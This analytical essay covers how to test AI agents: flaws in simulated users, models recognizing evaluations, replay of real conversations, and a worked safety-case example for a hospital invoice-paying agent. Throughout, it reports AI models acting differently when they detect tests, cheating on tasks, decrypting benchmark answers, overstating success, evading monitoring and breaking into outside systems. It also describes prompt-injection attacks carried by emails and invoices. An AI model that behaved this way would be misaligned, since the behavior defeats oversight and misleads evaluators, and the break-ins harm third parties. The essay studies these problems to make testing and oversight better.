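Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing measures could detect faults in simulated users. They deliberately introduced ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, favoring one agent, or approving broken work. Three published sets of measures each detected only five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had also designed the faults.

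Simulated users who approved broken work were especially hard to detect in a mixed group. The best of the new measures always ranked a group below a normal one when every user in it had this fault, but the new measures of group behavior did slightly worse than guessing when only half did. The behavioral part of the User-Sim Index did little better than guessing even when every user had the fault.

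One fault, which made simulated users leave before they had checked the work, improved some scores. The normal simulated users talked for longer than real people, so shortening their conversations made the statistics more realistic. The two errors partly cancelled out, as errors can in a driving simulator.

### Managers, colleagues and fraudsters

Some real managers approve broken work every day, though doing so counts as a fault in a simulated customer. Suppose an agent submits 100 faulty requests. A simulated manager who reads them all and catches 90% lets 10 through. A real manager who catches the same share of what he reads, but approves half the requests unread, lets 55 through. Testers can measure how often this happens only with real staff, as with the remote assistant who answered "No" about a school bus. They could mix faulty requests into a normal day's work and count the approvals.

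An agent at work also has to deal with several people who want different things. In a hospital, a doctor may want the earliest appointment for one patient, while a nurse wants to keep that slot free for emergencies and a manager wants to avoid overtime. If one language model plays all three, the simulated staff will probably compromise too easily and share blind spots. The customer studies can't be used to estimate the size of this error, because each conversation had only one user.

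People also change as they get used to an agent. Participants in the *Lost in Simulation* study spent 35 to 40 minutes on four tasks, which is too little time to learn which requests an agent tends to grant. Staff may check an agent's work less carefully after months without a mistake, much as safety drivers may pay less attention to a reliable car. Testers can script a simulated colleague to become careless, but they need observations of real staff to know how quickly that should happen.

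Fraudsters are a different problem because they repeat whatever works. Suppose one kind of false refund claim succeeds once in 200 attempts. An ordinary test might never include it, and a failure rate weighted by normal customer behavior would make it look negligible. But someone who can automate 1,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one refund, and can then reuse the successful wording. Testers therefore need people or models to search for weaknesses, and need to measure how much effort a successful fraud takes.

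### What real participants cost

In 2024, Yao and colleagues spent about $0.38 per task on the agent and $0.23 on the simulated customer, so simulating the customer in all 165 tasks cost about $38. The human studies don't include pay per task. At about ten minutes per task and an assumed $15 an hour, a participant would cost about $2.50, roughly ten times as much as the simulated customer. On the same assumptions, the 495 human conversations in the larger study would have cost a little over $1,200, before recruitment fees.

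Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the ranking holds. For the hospital with 300 appointment tasks, having people play the patients in all 300 would take only about 50 hours, or $750. The same number of hours from nurses at $60 an hour would add $3,000. The total of $3,750 is less than 1% of the $600,000 the hospital would spend building its simulated workplace.

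## When the agent can tell that it is being tested

Even with real people playing the patients, an agent might notice that the hospital's records are invented. If no doctor has ever cancelled and every patient has the same postcode, a language model can work out that it is in a test, an ability researchers usually call evaluation awareness or test recognition. The model may then behave differently.

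Simulation flaws are a simpler problem for driving systems than for AI agents. In the Munich experiment, CARLA's images made a steering system leave the road because they changed what it perceived. There is no sign that a driving system has ever inferred from odd-looking trees that it was in a simulator and driven more carefully. A flaw in a car simulator is therefore harmless if it doesn't affect perception. But even a flaw unrelated to the task can bias an agent's test, because the agent may notice the flaw and infer that it is being tested.

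Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability b when it thinks it is in a test and u when it doesn't. It recognizes a share q of the tests, and mistakes a share r of its real work for a test. If the tests otherwise resemble the work:

rate in tests − rate in real use = (q − r) × (b − u)

For example, the hospital's agent might recognize 90% of tests and mistake 5% of real jobs for tests. If it breaks a privacy rule 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise, it will break the rule in 1.9% of tests and 9.55% of real jobs. Running more tests won't correct this bias, which disappears only if the agent can't tell tests from real work or behaves the same in both.

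### How researchers measure test recognition

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, with up to five questions about whether each was an evaluation. A transcript's score is the share of answers that call it an evaluation. The AUROC is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random one from real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

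Scores depend heavily on how the questions are worded. A fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Li and colleagues treat scores from direct questioning as an upper limit on how often models recognize tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

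Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) scores these remarks on a scale, with a hedged one such as "this might be a test" scoring lower than a confident one. This method gives a lower limit, since a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Li and colleagues report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of recognition in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research's figure for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, was 60%. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model recognizes tests best.

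The third method is to examine the model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes as it reads. The probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a probe might only be detecting exam-like wording, which the model may not connect with being tested.

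### Whether recognition changes behavior

All three methods indicate that current models can often recognize tests. The evidence about how this affects the models' behavior is weaker, and the effect can go in either direction.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Telling the agents they were being evaluated didn't change their performance significantly, but telling them what the test measured shifted it substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The gap between tests and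 real use may partly reflect harder tests. The experiment with stated objectives is better evidence of a cause because the researchers changed only what the agents were told.

One of Anthropic's newest models seems more sensitive. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment. Because the added line also hinted at what the test measured, the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding.

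Researchers can also test for cause and effect by altering a model's internal signals. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that Anthropic suppressed signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if it had behaved well partly because it recognized the tests. However, suppressing a signal for suspicious content might also make a model less alert to real wrongdoing.

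Recognizing a test can make a model look worse, too. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google's Gemini models usually acted more safely when they recognized a test, but when a scenario seemed fictional, they tended to play along, sometimes by acting as a misbehaving AI. Recognizing a test can also inflate a capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

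Other studies found little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' saying they were being tested barely affected their behavior. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

Anthropic's more recent figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret. A model with access to internal signals reviewed each audit transcript, and another scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that test recognition was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. The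 43% gives some information about q in the formula but almost none about b − u.

Evaluators have already lost some results because models recognized the tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had clearly recognized all three scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). An outside evaluator also declined to issue an alignment assessment of a later model for a similar reason. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a capability level for stealth and situational awareness, which covers a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

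### Removing the clues

Testers can try to remove the clues that reveal a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that a detector relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Testers can easily change these. It takes much more work to fix simulated users who are too polite or to make hundreds of invented records agree with one another, and a better model may detect clues that the last one missed.

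This approach uses invented records, so it exposes little private data, though testers still need some real conversations for comparison. Testers can also write any rare emergency they like, but an extreme scenario can make the agent suspect a test. Ivanov says his tests for scheming, called LURE, are indistinguishable from production data, so the approach may work in at least some settings.

Developers could also keep descriptions of tests out of the text that models learn from. Cam (2026) proposes this in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, but acknowledges that the case for it rests mainly on intuition and conceptual argument.

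### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's main alternative resembles Waymo's practice of running new software on recordings of old drives. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation with an earlier model, pick one of the user's messages at random, and delete everything after it. The new model writes the next reply, and other models check it for misbehavior. No one answers that reply, so in driving terms this is an open-loop test.

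The researchers used three measures to compare replayed conversations with real ones and with traditional tests.

| Sign of test recognition | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector, when asked, calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
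| The model reasons about how it is being overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

By these measures, replay is far more realistic than the traditional tests. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model tested before release has to continue another model's conversations, and it might notice that the earlier replies aren't its own. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a real conversation seemed depended partly on which model had written it, which suggests that other models can detect differences in style.

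### How the forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI checked its forecasts by applying the same measurements after release. In 13 cases, a type of misbehavior became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. Guessing would do that well only about one time in 600. Predictions from a standard set of difficult prompts were right in seven cases, no better than chance.

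Forecasting the exact rate was harder. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is unsurprising, because common problems tend to stay common from one model to the next. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the actual rate than assuming no change did, but it was no better on average. It did better when rates changed substantially, with the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories.

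The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product, and estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but had updated the method after the model's release.

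OpenAI points out that replay saves labor because testers can increase coverage by paying for more computing instead of writing more scenarios. People still have to check that the grading models detect misbehavior.

Replaying old conversations is likely to miss rare failures, though. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as importance sampling does in driving validation. Oversampling can't reveal a failure that depends on a new tool, because no old conversation includes that tool.

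### Privacy and outside evaluators

Replay also requires access to people's conversations. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allowed it to use their data for improving its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, and conversations with attached files. The roughly 1.3 million remaining conversations therefore provide little evidence about work like a hospital's. The hospital could replay its own records, but it would need to protect patients' details, and it would have no agent records until its first agent started work.

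Outside evaluators usually can't see such records. When Williams and colleagues substituted WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold with recent private data to 2.44-fold. OpenAI adds that the people who agree to share their chats may include few with sensitive uses. WildChat may be good enough for a rough comparison of chatbots, but it contains nothing resembling a long job done in a company's software.

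### Simulating the replies of software tools

An unreleased model that edits files or sends messages might do real damage if it repeated an agent's past work on live systems. OpenAI therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. GPT-5.4 was given the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services.

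The test of realism was whether another copy of GPT-5.4, given one real continuation and one simulated one, could pick out the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it would choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A different or stronger model might still notice the difference, so these scores apply only to GPT-5.4 as the detector.

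This takes more work than replaying chats, because someone has to save the state of the code or database along with each conversation. OpenAI could use only sessions for which it had the full state of the code. The hospital would have to store old versions of patients' appointments, which is a greater privacy risk than storing the messages alone.

### Tests built from incidents, and watching real use

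Testers can build a test from a real failure. OpenAI says that improving its models on tests derived from incidents led to safer behavior in real use. One of these tests, based on an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, checks whether an agent facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness. A model might recognize a test modeled on a well-known incident.

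Incident tests need few private records but a lot of skilled labor. They can cover a very rare failure if it has already happened once.

Monitoring agents at work avoids the need to build a realistic test, although an agent may still suspect that it is being tested. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2%, and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. Each behavior therefore appeared in roughly 170 sessions, enough for a fairly precise estimate. OpenAI uses AI judges to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then has them investigate whether the model caused it. AI judges reduce how much people have to read, but this monitoring still involves looking through users' work, and it finds a rare failure only after someone has been exposed to it.

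### If the agent behaved the same either way

Some people think perfect realism is the wrong goal, because models keep getting better at recognizing tests and testers may never catch up. Testers wouldn't need to catch up if the model behaved the same way whether or not it recognized the test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. In the formula, b would then equal u, and q would no longer matter. Anthropic already asks Claude, in its published principles, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

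Invariance is hard to prove. A tester who only told the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study that they were being evaluated would have concluded that they were invariant, but naming the test's objective changed their behavior substantially. Invariance can also disappear between releases, as peralice's results for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggest. A model that behaves well whenever it has any doubt that a situation is real might still misbehave once it is certain, and no safe test can fully reproduce that certainty.

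Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, suggest avoiding this last problem by making real use look more like a test, so that a model can never be certain which it is in. Ivanov also considers it acceptable for models to suspect a test during real work. This would bring r closer to q, but it could make the agent less useful. For example, Gemini sometimes played along with whatever seemed fictional, and a hospital wouldn't want a model that does this to think the patients were invented.

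Invariance is still worth measuring, because large violations are cheap to detect. For another $12,000, the hospital could repeat its 3,000 runs after adding a line that names the behavior being tested. If the agent broke far fewer rules with the line than without it, the hospital would know not to rely on the original result. If the results didn't change, the hospital would still need to compare the test with records of real work.

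## Choosing the mix of simulation and real exposure for an agent

In this worked example, an imaginary group of hospitals wants an agent to pay its suppliers. All figures are invented. The group already has records of real work in its old invoices. It receives 20,000 supplier invoices a month, of which about 1,000 are for more than $10,000 and the rest average $1,000. The agent would compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, ask about any mismatch, and send the payment. The group has to decide what it can learn from a copy of its accounting software, what it can learn only from real invoices, and which mistakes it should make impossible.

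### Where the agent may work

The group first needs an operational design domain (ODD) for the agent. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea from driving to AI systems in general. A general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess the risks of all of them, so Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and not "generic" vehicles. Evidence that an agent pays invoices well wouldn't show that it negotiates prices well with the same suppliers.

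Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and the task | Paying for medical and office supplies |
| Users and agents | People who build, use or check the system, or whom it affects | Clerks, suppliers and the help desk |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | A scanned invoice that contains hidden instructions |
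| Protected characteristics | Traits such as race, sex or disability | Sole traders with foreign names, whose invoices the agent might question more often |
| Assets | What the organization could lose | Money, bank details, and patients' names on invoices |

Assessors consider combinations of the categories and ask what could go wrong. This is a good way to find hazards, but it doesn't set operating limits, as a driving ODD does for speed and weather, so the group has to add them. It might restrict the agent to established suppliers, invoices in dollars, and purchases with a matching order, and send everything else to a clerk. Ordinary software should enforce these conditions wherever it can, because the agent might misjudge whether an invoice meets them.

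### From harms to claims

Khlaaf also distinguishes a system's purpose from what makes it safe. "Pay every approved invoice by its due date" describes the agent's purpose, but an agent could do this perfectly and still spend so much in one day that the group couldn't pay its nurses. The group therefore has to list the harms that could come from an agent that works as intended, as well as those that could come from its mistakes.

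For this example, a serious error is a payment to the wrong account, a duplicate payment, or an overpayment of more than $500. The group wants to claim that the agent makes a serious error on fewer than one invoice in 10,000, and that fewer than one invoice in a million leads to a loss of more than $100,000. It also wants to claim that fraudsters can't redirect the group's payments and that the group can carry on if the agent stops working.

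### Counting the invoices

By the zero-failure rule, 30,000 invoices without a serious error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000. The group receives that many in six weeks. As with cars, a good enough agent could easily fail such a strict test by chance. The group could instead allow one error, which would take about 47,000 invoices, or ten weeks.

Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 3 million clean invoices, or 150 months. The group would probably have replaced the agent several times by then.

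Even the six-week figure is too optimistic, because it treats every invoice as a separate trial. Suppliers tend to use the same layout every month, so an agent that misreads one of a supplier's invoices will probably misread the next. Suppose each supplier sends m invoices, the variance for one invoice is σ², and the correlation between two invoices from the same supplier is ρ. The variance of the supplier's total number of errors then includes m separate variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

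mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in brackets shows how much the correlation increases the variance. A sample of n invoices therefore gives about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 600 suppliers send 50 invoices each and the correlation is 0.1, the term in brackets is 5.9, and the 30,000 invoices count as about 5,100 independent ones. Finding no serious errors would then rule out only error rates above about one in 1,700. At that rate the agent would make 12 serious errors a month.

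Waiting longer would help little. In a year the same suppliers would send 240,000 invoices, which would count as about 5,900 independent ones. The formula caps this count at 6,000, the number of suppliers divided by the correlation. The group would do better to spread its checks. Checking five invoices from each supplier, or 3,000 in all, would count as about 2,100, which is about two-fifths of the information in the original 30,000 for a tenth of the work. A standard electronic format might also reduce the correlation. If it fell to 0.01, the original 30,000 invoices would count as about 20,000.

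The formula is only a rough guide when errors are this rare. The group also has to estimate the correlation from common mistakes, such as wrong cost codes, because it will see few serious mistakes.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

| Claim | Main evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the written payment rules | Simulation | The group can copy the software and write unusual cases cheaply |
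| Fewer than one invoice in 10,000 has a serious error | Supervised work | The rate depends on the real mix of invoices |
| Fewer than one in a million costs over $100,000 | Hard limit | Measuring the rate would take 150 months |
| Fraudsters can't redirect payments | Hard limit, and attacks by testers | Fraudsters repeat whatever works |
| Clerks catch most of the agent's errors | Supervised work with planted errors | Simulated clerks don't get tired or busy |
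| The group can stop the agent and carry on | Drills | The result depends on the staff and the vendor |

If the payment software blocks any invoice payment over $10,000 until a person approves it, no invoice that the agent pays alone can cost $100,000. The group then has to show only that the limit works, which is much easier than measuring a one-in-a-million error rate. Testers can try an invoice for $10,001, one in another currency, and a large one split into several parts. They also need to check that the agent has no permission to change the limit. But if a clerk spends ten minutes approving each of the 1,000 larger invoices, the approvals will take about 167 hours a month and cost about $6,700 at $40 an hour.

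Many small errors could still add up to a large loss. The agent would pay about 900 of the smaller invoices each working day, worth about $900,000 in total. The group could hold these payments overnight while a simple program compares each one with the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's bank account on file. This check could miss an error if the agent had altered those records to resolve a mismatch, so the agent should have read-only access to them.

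### Approvers, the help desk and the vendor

During supervised work, the agent prepares each payment and a clerk approves it. At two minutes each, 30,000 approvals take 1,000 hours and cost $40,000. Unlike safety drivers, these clerks would otherwise process the payments themselves, so supervision may add little to the group's costs.

However, the clean record is only as reliable as the clerks' checks. If clerks catch 80% of serious errors, 30,000 apparently clean invoices put the true rate of such errors below one in 8,000 instead of one in 10,000, before the correction for suppliers. Testers could measure the catch rate by planting 100 faulty payments among the real ones and blocking any that a clerk approves. Khlaaf's list of human roles includes correcting errors, accepting accountability, and adding friction to a process. A manager who approves 500 payments in ten minutes is unlikely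 to correct any errors, though they may still be accountable for the payments.

A fraudster could phone the help desk and persuade staff to change a supplier's bank details. The agent would then pay the wrong account even though it had made no mistake. Testers should make such calls themselves. Even if the help desk refused 60 in a row, up to 5% of calls might still succeed, and a fraudster can keep calling. The group therefore needs another hard limit that blocks all payments to a new account until a clerk has phoned the supplier on the old number.

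An invoice can also carry an attack, because it comes from outside and the agent has to read it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

The test should also cover the vendor that supplies the agent, because the vendor can change the model or suffer an outage. In a three-day outage, about 2,850 invoices would pile up. If a clerk needs six minutes for each, clearing them would take 285 hours, and a group that had dismissed most of its clerks couldn't do it quickly. A drill at the end of a month would show whether the remaining staff still know how to process invoices without the agent.

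### Checking the copy against real work

In shadow running, the agent reads each new invoice and records what it would pay, while the clerks pay it as usual. This is an open-loop test, like Tesla's shadow mode, but paying one invoice seldom affects the next, so the open loop limits the group much less than it limits a car developer. Shadow running can't test conversations with suppliers, because the agent can't ask a question and wait for the answer. If 15% of invoices need a question, shadow running can fully test about 17,000 a month.

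The group has to review only the cases where the agent and the clerk disagree. If they disagree on 2% of the 17,000 invoices, reviewers have 340 cases a month, or about 57 hours of work at ten minutes each. They will miss any mistake that the agent and the clerk both make.

The group can run the same invoices through the simulated workplace and compare how the agent handles each one there and in real work. Serious errors are too rare to compare, but the group can compare how often the agent asks for help. Suppose the agent refers 6% of invoices to a clerk in the simulation and 11% in real work. The cause might be that delivery records reach the real system a day late but are always complete in the simulation. If so, the group would need to add the delay to the simulation before using it to estimate the clerks' future workload.

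### When a test can reach outsiders

The copy shouldn't be able to reach anyone outside the test. It can use a mail server that accepts messages without delivering them, an imitation of the bank, and passwords that don't work on real systems. With a live connection, the agent could harm people who never agreed to take part, just as a test car can on a public road.

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told its agents to target the company they broke into. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked both companies for information and was still assessing their replies in early December. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers such incidents.

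The hospital group should count any test linked to live systems as real exposure for third parties, even if all the invoices are fake. Someone who can cut the connection should watch the test, and the group should warn anyone whose systems the agent affects. It should also ask suppliers before sending them test messages, because a small firm might ship goods in response to a convincing fake order. Supervised work exposes suppliers too. If the agent wrongly rejects a sole trader's $900 invoice and the clerk agrees, the trader may be unable to wait another month for the money.

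### Opening in stages

As with robotaxis, the group should give the agent more freedom only after each stage has produced enough evidence.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the group needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Work on old and invented invoices, with no outside connection | No broken payment rules in 3,000 varied cases, and hard limits that withstand attack |
| Shadow | Read live invoices but send nothing | An explanation for every large disagreement with the clerks |
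| Supervised | Prepare payments and messages for a clerk to approve | 30,000 invoices without a serious error, and at least 90 of 100 planted errors caught |
| Small payments | Pay up to $1,000 alone | Evidence that its serious errors are no more common than the clerks' own |
| Larger payments | Pay up to $10,000 alone | No further stage, because people always approve the rest |

The supervised stage can't rule out 12 serious errors a month, because the invoices come from only 600 suppliers. With a limit of $1,000 per payment, 12 errors would cost at most $12,000 a month, which the group might accept, but with a limit of $10,000 they could cost $120,000. Before raising the limit, the group needs more informative evidence, perhaps from other hospitals that use the same agent with different suppliers.

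Once the agent pays small invoices on its own, the group can't depend on complaints to reveal the agent's errors. Suppliers will call if they aren't paid, but they may not call if they're paid twice. Staff therefore have to keep checking a sample of every supplier's invoices and comparing the group's records with the suppliers' statements.

### What reopens the case

The group should list in advance the events that will make it review its evidence, including a new model, a new tool or permission, a change to the accounting software or payment rules, the purchase of another hospital with its own suppliers, any serious error, and a fall in the share of planted errors that clerks catch. OpenAI has similar triggers for its risk reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every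 six months, and has to revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

Frequent model changes could make supervision expensive. If the vendor replaced the model every two months and the group went back to six weeks of full supervision each time, clerks would be approving every payment for about three-quarters of the year. The group could instead keep using the old version and run the new one in shadow on the same invoices. Where the two versions agree, the old version's record still counts as evidence. If they disagree on 1% of 30,000 invoices, reviewers would have 300 cases to examine, which would take about 50 hours. The contract should require the vendor to keep the old version available during the shadow run. The new version's conversations with suppliers would still need a supervised test.

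### What is easier and harder than with a car

Besides having exact copies of software and useful shadow running, the group can undo some mistakes, which no car developer can do. It can easily cancel a payment that waits overnight, but recovering one that has left the bank may depend on the recipient, and it cannot unsend a message. A full record of the agent's commands and messages also takes up far less space than camera and lidar data, so the group can keep everything. If it discovers a fault in March, it can search for every invoice the fault has affected since January. Qi and colleagues warn that such logs may need redaction, which applies here because some invoices name patients.

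The agent's task is more open-ended than driving. A car that meets a closed road can stop or turn around, whereas an agent that finds a delivery record missing might email a ward, approve the delivery itself or ask the supplier for a new invoice. Restricting the agent's permissions removes some of these options but also makes it less useful, because each restriction sends more invoices back to the clerks.

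Copies of one agent also fail in the same way, whereas clerks make different mistakes. If one of 20 copies misreads an invoice layout, the rest probably will too. If a fault affects 1% of the smaller invoices, the agent will make 190 wrong payments a month, worth about $190,000. A daily check that detects the fault would limit the damage to about nine payments, or $9,000. Other hospitals using the agent would have the same fault at the same time, and all of them would need the vendor's help.

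### How OpenAI's safety cases compare

OpenAI is building safety cases for its own models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

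In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's progress into three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's learned behavior, along with automatic filters and monitoring.

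The hospital group also expands its agent's access in steps, but keeps its hard limits at every stage. It can do this because the agent has one job. A general assistant for a whole company needs broad access to be useful, and fixed limits would block much of its legitimate work.

OpenAI's experience is also a reason to test the off switch. In September 2026, its monitoring detected a research agent's unauthorized outside contact within 15 minutes, but the work didn't stop until about two and a half hours later, 日本時事新聞 reports. The invoice agent would process nearly 300 of the smaller invoices in that time. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

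The group can't use OpenAI's safety case in place of its own. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a developer's safety framework, a policy for the whole organization, from a safety case, which assesses a particular system. Evidence from the developer could support a narrow part of the group's argument, such as a claim that the model rarely evades monitoring. That evidence is stronger if outsiders have checked it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. None of this work can show whether the agent reads a particular supplier's invoices correctly.

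### Whether the driving model transfers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* supports borrowing safety cases from nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. It argues that an explicit case helps stress-test a developer's reasoning about risk, and that regulators could use one to check whether the developer has met its obligations.

Khlaaf strongly supports using ODDs but doubts that failure rates transfer. Hardware parts fail partly at random, so engineers can measure how long they last. Software failures are systematic, so the same conditions produce the same failure until someone changes the design. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and does little to uncover the underlying faults. Machine learning adds another difficulty because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

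This objection is a good reason not to rely on a clean record alone, but counting is still useful. A fault in the invoice agent may be entirely systematic even though the invoices that trigger it arrive irregularly. The error rate is then the share of invoices that trigger any fault, and the group can estimate it as long as the model and the mix of invoices stay the same. The correlation between invoices from one supplier is a sign of systematic failure, and the calculation can allow for it. Counting stops giving a reliable estimate when a fraudster chooses the invoice or the vendor changes the model, so the group needs hard limits for fraud and a new review after each change.

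*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which aims to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, defines a safety case as applying to a given context. The invoice agent has such a context because the group can state the conditions it works in, count its tasks and limit the losses. An agent that has access to all of a company's software and is told to help wherever it can doesn't have one. Its testers wouldn't know which 30,000 tasks to count, because they couldn't say what a representative sample of its work would be.
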